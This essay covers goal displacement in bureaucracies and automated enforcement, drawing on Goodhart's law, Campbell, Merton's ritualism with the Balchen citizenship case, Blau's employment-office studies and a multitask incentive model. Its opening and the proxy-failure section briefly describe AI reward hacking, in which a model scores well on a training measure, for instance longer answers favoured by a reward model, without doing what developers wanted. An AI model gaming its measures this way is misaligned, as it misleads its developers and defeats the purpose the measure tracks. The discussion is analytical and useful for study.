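# Means-ends inversion in bureaucracies and automated rule enforcement

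## How a rule or measure comes to displace its goal

Goal displacement occurs when an organization comes to pursue something other than the goal its founders set. Sociologists found it in government offices, and economists found it in central banks and state factories. Computer scientists now find it in AI systems and call it reward hacking. This happens when a system scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it, but doesn't do what they wanted the measure to capture.

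Machines also apply many rules that officials used to apply. In automated enforcement, a machine such as a traffic camera or a language model reading files applies a rule without a human deciding each case. One far-reaching claim is that a machine enforcing the goals a regime's founders wrote into it would preserve the letter of those goals but not their purpose. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary and some idea of why rules and measures fail when people apply them.

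A public library can illustrate the terms. Its goal, the outcome it exists to bring about, is that people in the town can read the books they want. A rule is a standing instruction for a class of cases, such as the requirement that borrowers return a book within three weeks or pay a fine. A proxy is a measurable quantity or checkable condition that stands in for a goal nobody can observe directly. Librarians cannot watch people read, so they count loans. Discretion is an enforcer's authority to interpret a rule or depart from it in a particular case, as when a librarian waives the fine of a man who spent the month in hospital. Gaming means improving one's standing under a rule or measure without advancing its purpose, as when a branch manager who fears closure borrows and returns forty novels every evening. Goal displacement has occurred when the library clears its shelves of everything but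 thrillers because thrillers are borrowed most often.

People often confuse two failures. Suppose a flood shuts the library for a month and the librarian then fines everyone whose books came back late. She has followed the letter of the rule but defeated its purpose. This is means-ends inversion, the form of goal displacement in which an enforcer treats a rule or procedure as the end rather than the means. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word ritualism for following a prescribed procedure after giving up or forgetting its goal. The librarian gains nothing by it and may be honest, whereas the manager with the forty novels knowingly raised a score without serving the goal.

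The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. More discretion would let the librarian forgive the flood fines, but it would also give the manager more room to decide what counts as a loan. Proxy fixation, which falls between the two, means continuing to pursue a proxy after it has stopped tracking the goal. A library board that still celebrates the loan count after learning about the novels is doing this, even if it is acting in good faith.

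### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known remark about proxies comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out how predictable the demand for money was (how much money people and firms chose to hold). In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that he and his colleague Andrew Crockett found a fairly stable relation between the money stock, incomes and interest rates. If the relation held, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting the direct controls on bank lending that had been in place, more or less continuously, since 1939. After the controls ended in 1971, bank lending and broad money (£M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the relation implied. The relation had broken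 down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains how £M3, a measure of the money supply, stopped being a reliable guide to the economy. Before 1971 a cartel of the big banks fixed both lending and deposit rates. The spread between them therefore stayed constant throughout the period the data covered, and no statistical estimate could detect its influence. The 1971 reform ended the cartel along with the lending controls, and banks competing for market share bid up deposit rates while holding lending rates down. At times the spread turned negative, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. These transactions raised £M3 but meant little for the real economy. M1, a narrower total, continued to behave much as predicted. Goodhart had advised the Bank in February 1971 to rely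 on M1 after the reform, for roughly this reason, but the advice reached the Treasury only in muted form. Other economists blamed lax policy and a supply shock, and Goodhart concedes that policy was far too weak, so the breakdown of the proxy was only part of what went wrong.

The same thing was happening in most other developed countries, where the relation that broke down most emphatically was the one for whichever monetary total the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this into what he later called a jocular footnote. In a first-person entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he repeats the footnote's claim that a regularity found in past data tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He adds that he based it on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis. He also notes, as later users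 of the law tend not to, that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may hold back from intervening when they notice those they regulate manipulating the figure.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on how to evaluate government programs, proposed two "pessimistic laws", which later writers combine as Campbell's law. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it is meant to track. Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's law because it covers damage to the activity as well as the measure becoming less informative.

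Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Police could raise the rate simply by leaving a citizen's complaint unrecorded, or by recording it only after solving the crime. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found a worse practice, which worked through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the department's rate. Burglars who admitted to more crimes were therefore punished less, and Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false.

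In Texarkana, contractors who taught underachieving schoolchildren were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. They taught the pupils the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, the contractors replied that the agreement had defined the goal as a better score on that one test. They had an arguable case under the wording of the contract, but most people still found what they did scandalous.

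Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Much of it came from other people's fieldwork, including the examples from Peter Blau's employment office and from Soviet factories. His best comparison comes from Chicago, where elaborate safeguards surrounded the vote count and hardly any surrounded the census, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently almost nobody had used the census to decide anything. Two statistics from one city cannot establish a law, but the comparison suggests that figures become unreliable because people use them to make decisions, rather than because they are collected carelessly.

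The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which discusses the audit of British universities and the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. Her example was the upper second-class degree, or 2.1. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student from another. She credited Keith Hoskin with connecting the idea to Goodhart. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but also stronger. Goodhart wrote that regularities *tend* to collapse, while Strathern's sentence makes no exception for the targets that remain fairly good measures.

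### Four ways a proxy can fail

None of these formulations explains how the failure happens. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four mechanisms and illustrated them all with basketball, using height as a proxy for skill. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added simple models and subdivided some of the mechanisms.

An imperfect proxy is enough to cause regressional failure, because selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A basketball coach who picks the tallest people will get some good players, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player who is six foot three.

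A small calculation makes this exact. Say a city hires building inspectors by examination, and each applicant's score equals true ability plus an error that has nothing to do with ability (luck with the questions, a bad night's sleep). Ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8. The error averages zero with a standard deviation of 6, and both follow the normal bell curve. The variances are then 64 and 36, so scores have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Of any applicant's lead over the average score, the expected share that reflects ability is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64:

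expected ability = 50 + 0.64 × (score − 50)

The remaining 0.36 of the lead is expected error. When the city hires more selectively, the lead grows and the error grows with it.

| Applicants hired | Average score | Average ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 58.0 | 55.1 | 2.9 |
| Top tenth | 67.5 | 61.2 | 6.3 |
| Top hundredth | 76.7 | 67.1 | 9.6 |

The gap more than triples from the first row to the last. But ability also rises, so the city is right to hire the top scorers, and its only mistake would be to take their scores at face value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a general formula that reduces to the same ratio of variances when goal and error are independent. They call this situation benign because ability keeps improving as the cutoff rises, even though the correlation between score and ability among the people selected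 falls toward zero.

Much depends on whether the measure's errors follow a bell curve, which makes huge errors very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze errors that instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from great ability, and among the top scores, higher scores go with lower values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which selecting ever more strictly on the measure drives the expected value of the goal down to zero. They leave for future work the empirical question of whether measures in actual use have such errors.

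In extremal failure, the proxy reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) liken regressional failure to interpolating within one's data and extremal failure to extrapolating beyond it. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply, with no sign of the change in the earlier data.

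Causal failure comes from acting on the proxy instead of selecting by it. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake. So does a teacher who changes the grades in the register, since this doesn't add to what the pupils know. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from AI. If informative answers happen to be long, a model that grades answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

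Adversarial failure requires someone else with their own aims. Aspiring professionals lie about their height. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The Texarkana contractors and the police departments with cooperative burglars are also examples.

Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original law, but Goodhart's own account of 1971 fits the causal variant better. The Bank itself removed the arrangements that had kept the relation steady, and the banks and companies that then upset it were pursuing market share and profit and did not need to care what happened to £M3. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure hardly seems to be what the original law was about, and that Garrabrant's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of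 much use. The breadth is awkward for enforcement because the category includes a contractor who cheats, a citizen who adjusts to a rule and an official who flatters his superiors, though each calls for a different response.

The scheme deals with measures, but it also applies to the librarian and her flood fines, because the condition that triggers a rule is a proxy too. The library's rule treats lateness as a sign of carelessness, which works tolerably well in ordinary months. A flood falls outside the range of cases that the rule's author had in mind, so the fines are an example of extremal failure even though no one is maximizing anything.

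### What automation might change

Automation could worsen goal displacement by removing discretion. When a machine issues the fines, no official is there to hear about circumstances such as a flood. How much is lost depends on how officials used their discretion. Campbell remarked that administrators like to make exceptions even to rules they designed themselves, and he thought that admitting people to programs strictly by a score would be fairer than the usual procedures.

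A machine may also optimize a proxy harder than people do. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the size of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they consider the problem critical for AI. A hiring committee that picks the best of fifty applicants stays within the range of the table above, while a system that picks the best of millions of options goes far beyond its last row, where the shape of the error distribution matters most. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) also treat overemphasis on metrics as a basic problem for the field in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*.

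If a machine applies the same test every time, people can also learn by trial exactly what it will accept. The one practical defense Garrabrant offers against ordinary adversaries is to keep the proxy secret. Human inspection has some of that protection already, because inspectors vary and nobody can be sure what a given inspector will overlook.

Three other effects of automation would work in the opposite direction. Merton traced ritualism partly to officials' anxiety about their careers, and a machine has no career to protect, so automation might remove one motive for ritualism. Automation might also make measurement more accurate. If the city in the example could halve the standard deviation of its examination error, from 6 to 3, the gap between score and ability among the top hundredth would shrink from 9.6 points to 2.8, and the average ability of the people hired would rise from 67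 to 70. Finally, a language model, unlike a traffic camera, might take account of a rule's purpose as well as its words, if its operators let it. For instance, it might recognize that a fine for lateness was never meant for borrowers who found the doors locked.

The cases test these six possibilities. The first involve officials who had no machines, because automation cannot have caused displacement that happened without it.

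## Merton's ritualism and the case of Bernt Balchen

In November 1929 the Norwegian aviator Bernt Balchen piloted the first flight over the South Pole, on an expedition led by the American explorer Richard Byrd. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become a US citizen. The Department of Labor later refused him citizenship papers because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous US residence he needed.

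Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) reprints the 1940 essay that made this refusal a standard example of red tape. Merton took the story from a newspaper report of June 1931. The reporter protested that Balchen had traveled on an American-flagged ship, as an invaluable member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America in a region with an American claim. The Bureau of Naturalization replied that it could not "proceed on the assumption that Little America is American soil", because it had no authority over international questions. Merton saw this as the work of the "bureaucratic virtuoso", an official who never forgets a rule that binds him and so cannot help many of his clients.

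### What the officials could have decided

The officials may have had little choice, though Merton blamed their attitude to rules. *In re Hilden* (Rifkind, 1945), a federal judge's ruling on a later applicant, traces the history of the residence rule. An act of 1813 barred anyone who had left US territory at any time during the required five years. Congress dropped that condition in 1848, and from 1906 an applicant had to satisfy a court that he had "resided continuously" in the country. Judges treated this as a question of fact, and one appeals court held that a man had kept his residence despite a forced absence. But in 1929 Congress provided that any continuous absence of a year or more would break the residence.

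The new limit took effect on July 1, 1929, while Balchen was in Antarctica, and the court in *In re Roerich* held that it covered everyone who petitioned after that date. When he left in 1928, a judge could still have considered whether he had really given up his American home, but by the time he returned in 1930, the length of his absence decided the question.

The bureau's position on Little America was also well founded, since a naturalization clerk who ruled otherwise would have been making foreign policy. The United States had never made a territorial claim in Antarctica, according to *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, and in 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had taken the view that discovering unknown land and formally taking possession of it were not enough for sovereignty.

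The refusal probably did defeat the rule's purpose. Rifkind presumed that one aim of the five-year requirement was to expose applicants to American institutions, and Balchen had spent his absence living and working with an American expedition. But Congress had created the gap between the rule's wording and its purpose by replacing a judge's inquiry with a count of days.

No higher authority seems to have made an exception for him. On December 3, 1930, a member of the House introduced a resolution to make Balchen a citizen. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Legislation to Confer Citizenship Upon Albert Einstein* (1934), a Justice Department memo by J.T. Fowler, the House never took final action on the resolution, and Balchen meanwhile obtained citizenship under the general statutes. SNAC's *Balchen, Bernt, 1899-1973*, an entry in a directory of archival records,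 dates his citizenship to 1931.

Parham and Spangler (1996), in *Bernt Balchen*, the Library of Congress's guide to his papers, instead credit his citizenship to a special act of Congress in 1930. That is hard to reconcile with a refusal in June 1931, and Fowler got his information from the bureau only a few years after the event. Congress awarded Balchen a gold medal in 1930, which may explain the confusion. The one-year limit, as worded, should have barred Balchen for several more years. Fowler did not explain how he got past it, though someone may have interpreted it generously.

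Fowler's memo also contains what may be a better example of literalism than Merton's. Congress had often naturalized people by name, but by 1934 the bureau's officials had come to doubt that it could, because the Constitution refers to "an uniform Rule of Naturalization". They cited no authorities and relied on the wording alone. Fowler answered that the framers wanted to stop a person from being a citizen in one state and an alien in another, which had been possible while the states controlled naturalization. A special act for Einstein would not cause that problem. No statute required the officials to read the clause this way, so their attitude to rules is a more plausible explanation here.

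### The four steps

Merton started from Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy dwelt on its precision, reliability and efficiency. Merton accepted that account and asked what the same structure does badly. His argument runs as follows:

1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably and keep strictly to regulations.
2. Their devotion turns the rules into absolutes, which officials no longer see as relative to a set of purposes.
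3. Officials then adapt poorly to special conditions that the authors of the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. The features that make the organization efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in specific instances.

The second step most needs defending, and Merton supported it with a comparison to bridge building. Engineers make a bridge's supports stronger than the expected load requires. Organizations likewise instill a stronger sense of duty than the work strictly requires, as a margin of safety, so that discipline will hold. In Merton's view, this extra devotion does harm, unlike the extra strength in a bridge, because officials transfer it from the organization's aims to the particular behavior that the rules prescribe. This transfer is means-ends inversion, and Merton's explanation of it is psychological.

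Merton also drew on Thorstein Veblen's idea of trained incapacity, in which a person's abilities become blind spots once conditions change. The critic Kenneth Burke had illustrated it with chickens that learn to come for food when a bell rings. When the farmer rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter, they come because they have learned the lesson well. Similarly, an official who has handled thousands of ordinary applications correctly may fail to notice that the next one is different.

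Merton thought officials seldom see the problem because a procedure introduced for a technical reason becomes, for them, a symbol of their office and their standing in it. They come to regard the procedure as morally right, so a proposal to change it feels like an attack. This would explain why pointing out that a rule has stopped working often fails to persuade the people who apply it.

All of this was a hypothesis. Merton supported it with illustrations, mostly from other writers, and did not compare offices that demanded more devotion with those that demanded less.

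### Which causes need people

Merton traced these feelings to the way an office is organized, beginning with the graded career. Promotion by seniority, regular raises and a pension all reward conformity, so officials become timid and too concerned with following the regulations strictly. Because they are promoted by seniority, officials also barely compete with one another. They develop a strong solidarity, which they may use to defend their own interests against the public or an elected superior. Merton cited a report that officials who resented a domineering new chief would bring him more documents than he could sign, let alone read.

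Officials also take pride in routines they have mastered and resist changes that others impose. Merton found the same pride among pickpockets, who delight in the difficult task of emptying a left front trouser pocket.

The remaining cause is impersonal treatment. General rules require officials to sort people into categories by fixed criteria, so officials disregard the peculiarities of each case. The client, who knows what is special about his problem, finds this arrogant. He can protest to other officials, but they tend to stand by their colleague, and he cannot take his business elsewhere as he could with a private firm.

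Careers, seniority, solidarity and pride can only influence people, who have something to lose or be proud of. Impersonal treatment requires only a general rule, a set of categories and someone or something to apply them. Trained incapacity falls in between because it requires a learner and a change of conditions, but no emotion. Of the four steps, the second likewise depends on feelings, while the third and fourth can follow from the rule alone, because no author of a general rule foresees every case.

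Rifkind's own decision in 1945 shows that an official's feelings may matter little to the outcome. The applicant had left the United States voluntarily but had then been unable to return within the year, and he had never abandoned his American residence. Rifkind understood the purpose of the residence rule and wrote that the facts gave him "a strong motive to find a way to grant this applicant's petition". As a federal judge he held office for life, so he had no pension or promotion to protect. He nevertheless found himself "powerless" and denied the petition, because Congress had listed the exceptions to the one-year limit and involuntary absence was not among them.

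Rifkind deferred to the legislature, which is usually what people want judges to do. He neither forgot the goal nor gave it up, so his decision was not ritualism. Yet the applicant fared no better than he would have with Merton's virtuoso, and a machine programmed with the one-year limit would have refused him too. Taking away officials' careers and anxieties would therefore remove one source of rigid decisions but leave another, the lack of authority to depart from the rule.

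### Ritualism among five responses

Merton had placed ritualism in a wider scheme two years before the essay on bureaucracy. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) distinguished the goals a culture sets for its members from the means it permits them to use. People can accept or abandon either one, which gives four responses. A fifth, rebellion, replaces both.

| Response | Approved goals | Approved means |
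|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts |
| Innovation | Accepts | Abandons |
| Ritualism | Abandons | Accepts |
| Retreatism | Abandons | Abandons |
| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces |

The article is mainly about innovation, Merton's term for such things as fraud in pursuit of wealth or secretly hitting the star of the opposing football team. Gaming is often innovation in this sense. The library manager who borrowed forty novels every evening achieved a success that everyone approved of, but used means that nobody would have accepted. Ritualism is the opposite response, and Merton mentioned the bureaucrat as an example. He meant these as responses to particular situations, so the same person may be a ritualist at the office and an innovator when he cheats on his taxes.

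Merton's 1938 and 1940 works explain ritualism differently. In the 1938 account, the ritualist gives up a goal he finds he cannot reach, but he keeps following the approved means because he has absorbed them so thoroughly. In the 1940 account, the official need not have failed at anything, because discipline alone shifts his attachment from the goal to the rule. The 1938 explanation would therefore call for goals that people can reach, while the 1940 explanation would call for less intense discipline. Merton also observed in 1938 that ritualists may convince themselves that the procedure still serves its purpose. An official's sincere belief that he is serving the goal is therefore poor evidence that he is.

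### Testing the thesis

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner found that a rule's effects depended on who had made it and why, which suggests that discipline alone does not explain devotion to rules. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), he described a gypsum mine and factory where managers and workers alike ignored a smoking ban imposed by an insurance company. Both sides supported the safety rules, which they had helped to shape. Rules that one side used to punish the other, such as those on absence, produced resentment and evasion.

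In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his book on bureaucracy, the French sociologist Michel Crozier (1964) judged the account of punitive rules to be Gouldner's decisive contribution. Impersonal rules relieve the tension created by close supervision, but they also keep workers poorly motivated, so managers conclude that close supervision is necessary. Supervisors and workers can both use such rules to bargain, because either side can insist on them or let them lapse. Crozier doubted Gouldner's claim that rules based on expertise avoid these problems, because he thought the evidence inadequate.

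Crozier studied two French organizations, which he called the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly. Rules there prescribed each job in detail, and competitive examinations and seniority decided nearly all promotions. He accepted that Merton's explanation still held in part, especially for older bureaucracies that drilled their staff for life, but he thought it portrayed officials as too passive. In his account, the old-fashioned clerk who followed instructions to the letter was protecting himself against harsh punishment for mistakes. A group of employees could also use ritualism to keep outsiders from interfering in its work, by treating its own narrow task as an end in itself. Members enforced this on one another, so Crozier saw what looked like excessive conformity from outside as a rational response to what colleagues expected.

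His best evidence is the *grève du zèle*, a form of strike that French civil servants used repeatedly. They obeyed every regulation to the letter, which slowed work until the organization was paralyzed. People who strike this way still understand what the rules are for. They know that the office depends on their willingness to depart from the rules, and they withdraw that willingness to gain a better bargain. A machine that followed the same regulations exactly could cause the same paralysis without anyone intending it, unless someone had first found out what employees had been doing beyond the rules.

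The Monopoly's lower supervisors also fit Merton's account poorly. They worked under some of the strictest rules Crozier saw, but most were not ritualists. They took no pride in their work and rarely held strong opinions about it, which made them retreatists in Merton's scheme. According to legend, they had been ritualists when they still had some power, which fits the idea that ritualism is a way of protecting something. But Crozier conceded that his model rested on specifically French cases, and it is easier to attribute a motive such as self-protection to a group than to demonstrate it.

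He also asked why such organizations do not correct themselves. He defined a bureaucratic organization as one that cannot learn from its errors. In his account, a rule that handles a case badly creates pressure for a more complete and binding rule, and decisions move upward, away from anyone who knows the case firsthand. The law applied to Balchen partly followed this pattern. After a court found in 1930 that the one-year limit did not cover absences between petition and hearing, Congress amended the law in 1938 to cover them. The power to make an exception for one deserving man lay with Congress, where the resolution to naturalize Balchen stalled in the House.

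Congress, however, could adjust the law in light of experience. JTA's *Minor Bills Offered to Mend Immigration Laws*, a news agency report, describes a bill by Congressman Bloom of New York to exempt people who were abroad for an American institution of scientific research. In 1936 Congress exempted some researchers, along with certain government employees and people in foreign commerce, but it severely restricted the exemption two years later.

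Merton's thesis also implies that working in a bureaucracy makes people less flexible. The sociologist Melvin Kohn tested this in *Bureaucratic Man* (1971), using interviews with 3,101 men who represented those in civilian jobs across the United States. He measured how bureaucratic an organization was by its number of levels of supervision. Men in more bureaucratic organizations were slightly more flexible intellectually, more open to new experience and more inclined to value self-direction. This was partly because bureaucracies hired better-educated men, but Kohn attributed more of the difference to greater job protection, somewhat higher pay and more complex work.

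Later research on managers is consistent with this. In *Organizational Rules and the "Bureaucratic Personality"* (1998), Barry Bozeman and Hal Rainey compared managers in government and business and found that the business managers were more inclined to want additional rules.

Neither survey included observations of officials deciding cases. An official who is open-minded in an interview may still refuse an application because he has no authority to grant it, as Rifkind did. The surveys are therefore evidence against Merton's account of how bureaucracy affects people, but much weaker evidence against his third and fourth steps. Kohn's result most undermines Merton's claim about careers. Merton thought that secure, graded careers made officials timid, but Kohn found that job protection was among the likely reasons for their flexibility. Kohn's finding is closer to the view of Peter Blau, who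 had watched officials at work and concluded that insecurity makes them rigid.

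## Blau's studies of an employment office and an enforcement agency

Blau reached that view by watching officials in two American government agencies in 1948 and 1949, spending about three months in each. One was a state employment office that matched unemployed people with jobs. The other was a federal agency whose agents checked whether employers obeyed a labor law. About twenty people worked in each. Blau had hoped to compare a public office with a private firm, but he could not get access to a firm.

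The study was Blau's doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, under Merton's supervision. Scott and Calhoun, two of his former students, describe in their memoir *Peter Michael Blau* how he adopted a method from research on industrial workers, systematically recording how colleagues dealt with one another as well as interviewing and informally observing them. He published the results as *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* in 1955 and revised the book in 1963. His evidence is much closer to officials' daily work than Merton's illustrations, but it comes from only two offices. In *Formal Organization*, Blau (1957) conceded that a study of a single organization cannot support a generalization, however many of its members the researcher observes.

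### Counting interviews, then placements

Managers at the employment office first judged interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers responded by keeping interviews short, and few applicants got jobs. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, used the case to distinguish how hard people work from what they work on. An interviewer who talks earnestly to job seekers all day still achieves nothing if nobody contacts an employer.

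The managers then began to record referrals (sending an applicant to an employer), placements (the employer hiring that applicant), and ratios such as placements per interview. Hurried interviews now hurt an interviewer's record. An interviewer who saw forty people and placed two looked worse than one who saw twenty and placed four, and everybody in the office could see the figures.

This had some benefits. Blau reported that productivity rose, that interviewers got on better with their supervisors and that they treated clients more impartially. He explained the impartiality by the interviewers' interest in placements, which led them to ignore personal considerations because liking a client did nothing for their record. This often led to conflicts with clients. Interviewers then complained and joked about those clients with their colleagues, which relieved the tension and made it easier to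 stay detached. In *Introduction*, an essay on Blau's career, Calhoun and Scott treat this explanation as typical of his early method, in which he explained the connection between two features of an organization by looking at what its members did.

A client's need also had no effect on the placement count. Campbell, citing the revised edition of Blau's book, noted that interviewers concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service. Choosing the clients who are most likely to succeed is called creaming.

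Creaming can waste an office's time even when every placement is real, because the office counts jobs that clients would have found anyway the same as jobs they found only with its help. Suppose one client has an 80 percent chance of finding work alone and a 90 percent chance with an interviewer's help. Another has a 10 percent chance alone and a 40 percent chance with help. An interviewer who wants a good record will help the first client, who is more than twice as likely to find work with help. Yet help raises the first client's chances by 10 percentage points and the second client's by 30.

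The managers partly dealt with the neglect by giving the hardest cases to a special unit. Interviewers also competed with each other. The office expected them to share the job openings that employers reported, but some kept openings to themselves because a placement counted only for the person who made it.

Blau compared a competitive group of interviewers with a cooperative one. He found that competitive interviewers individually produced more than others, so anyone who looked only at individual records would have concluded that competition worked. But he also found that a group in which competition was common produced less. An interviewer who hides an opening for a welder benefits only if a welder happens to reach his desk, and a colleague talking to a welder at the next desk doesn't know the job exists.

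Blau pointed to differences in how managers treated the groups. Members of the cooperative group had more secure jobs, and their supervisor relied less on the records when rating them. This fits the idea that pressure to score well caused the hoarding, but two small groups are too few to show which difference mattered.

The records also changed how supervisors behaved. The more a supervisor relied on them to evaluate subordinates, the larger the share of conversations that subordinates started. Blau compared this to an automobile assembly line, where the moving belt sets the pace and the foreman spends his time helping workers who have run into trouble. Supervisors who could read the results in a table had less need to check on subordinates and could leave them considerable discretion in how they did the job. Impersonal control therefore does not have to reduce discretion, though the interviewers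 used some of their discretion to hide job openings.

### The quota of eight cases

The federal enforcement agency set its agents a quota of eight cases a month. V. F. Ridgway discussed this quota in a 1956 article on the harm performance measures can do, which the accounting professor James R. Martin has summarized. Toward the end of the month, agents picked easy cases they could finish quickly, while some harder and more urgent cases waited. They didn't have to falsify anything to meet the quota this way. Such a quota counts a quick case the same as a long one, so an agent who is two cases behind on the 25th has good reason to look for two quick ones.

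Ridgway found the same habit in manufacturing. Managers with a monthly production quota worked through the easy orders as the deadline approached, regardless of when the orders had arrived. Managers trying to set monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance.

Ridgway doubted that using more than one measure would be a sufficient remedy. Someone with several targets has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Managers can settle this by combining the targets into a weighted score, but then they must choose the weights. When the US Air Force used a composite score, crews became antagonistic toward one another and morale fell. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at the employment office, where a wider set of figures discouraged hurried interviews but encouraged people to compete.

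### Insecurity and rigid officials

The interviewers who hoarded openings and the agents who saved easy cases for the end of the month were gaming the measures, often in ways their managers could have predicted. Little of this resembles Merton's ritualism, because the interviewers were not devoted to a procedure and the agents knew which cases were urgent.

Blau saw some officials cling to rules, but he attributed this more to insecurity than to attachment to the rules themselves. An official who is unsure of his standing with superiors and colleagues can protect himself by following the rules to the letter, as Crozier's old-fashioned clerks did. In the enforcement agency, newcomers were more inclined than experienced agents to resist changes in the regulations, which is the opposite of what one would expect if rigidity came from years of discipline and habit.

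Blau wrote that judging officials by results encourages them to take responsibility for complex tasks, but also makes them anxious in ways that interfere with decisions. This complicates the usual case for replacing detailed rules with targets, because an agency might drop a rule to give its staff more freedom, then introduce a target that makes them too nervous to use that freedom.

The enforcement agents also broke rules in ways that helped the agency. The agency required them to take difficult questions only to their supervisor and forbade them to consult one another. But the supervisor also rated them, and asking for help meant revealing what they did not know, so they regularly asked their colleagues instead. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, gives informal consultation as an example of an unofficial practice that relieves the anxiety caused by statistical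 evaluation and restores efficiency. Consultation also threatened the group's cohesion, because the agents whom others consulted most gained status. The agents who sought advice tended to be especially sociable, which helped restore equality.

The agents' handling of bribes is harder to judge. A rule required them to report any employer who offered one, so that the government could prosecute. They refused the money but seldom reported the offer, and they disapproved strongly of colleagues who reported one. An attempted bribe put the employer in a weak position, which the agent could use to make him comply with the labor law. The agents arguably served the purpose of the law better by breaking the rule about bribes. However, their superiors could not easily check this, because an agent who kept an offer quiet to use as leverage would look much the same on paper as one who had accepted it.

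Merton had emphasized how rules and procedures disrupt an organization. Blau thought this disruption often led to new practices, such as the special unit and the informal consultations, which then caused difficulties of their own. The officials he studied adjusted continually, unlike those in Crozier's French organizations, but some of their most useful adjustments broke the rules.

### Dividing ten hours between two tasks

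In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a multitask model that explains why a sensible person might behave like Blau's interviewers. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer values all of them but can measure only some. Paying for the measured tasks may make the worker try harder, but it also draws effort away from the others.

Consider an interviewer who has ten hours a week for two tasks that she finds equally tiring. She spends some of them interviewing job seekers, which the office counts, and the rest persuading employers to list openings, which it does not. Since neither task achieves anything without the other, suppose that the value of her week is the product of the two:

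value = counted hours × uncounted hours

Five hours on each task gives the highest value, 25. On a flat salary she has no reason to prefer either task, so she will divide her time as the office asks. If the office then pays a bonus of even a few cents for each hour of interviewing, she will earn more by interviewing than by calling employers. She will spend all ten hours interviewing, and the value will fall to zero. It will still be zero if the bonus persuades her to work twelve hours, because twelve hours of interviewing multiplied by zero hours of calls is zero.

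Most people care at least a little about whether their work does any good. Suppose the interviewer gets as much satisfaction from each unit of value as she would from an extra 50 cents. If she spends *c* hours interviewing and the bonus is *b* dollars an hour, she will choose *c* to make this sum as large as possible:

*b* × *c* + 0.50 × *c* × (10 − *c*)

The best choice is *c* = 5 + *b*, up to the limit of ten hours. Each dollar of bonus therefore moves one hour from the uncounted task to the counted one.

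| Bonus per counted hour (dollars) | Counted hours | Uncounted hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first dollar reduces the value by only 1, but the last two reduce it by 16. Her concern for the result protects the office against a weak incentive but not a strong one.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it may be best to pay a flat wage, even if the employer could easily measure something else. They also considered dividing the tasks among different workers, so that rewarding one task would not draw effort from another. The employment office did something like this when it set up the special unit, but this would have helped only if managers did not judge that unit by its placements too.

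The example is deliberately severe because it makes both tasks essential and fixes the total hours. An incentive can do more good than harm where people would otherwise do little work, or where the counted task is most of the job. That may be why productivity at Blau's office rose despite the hoarding and creaming.

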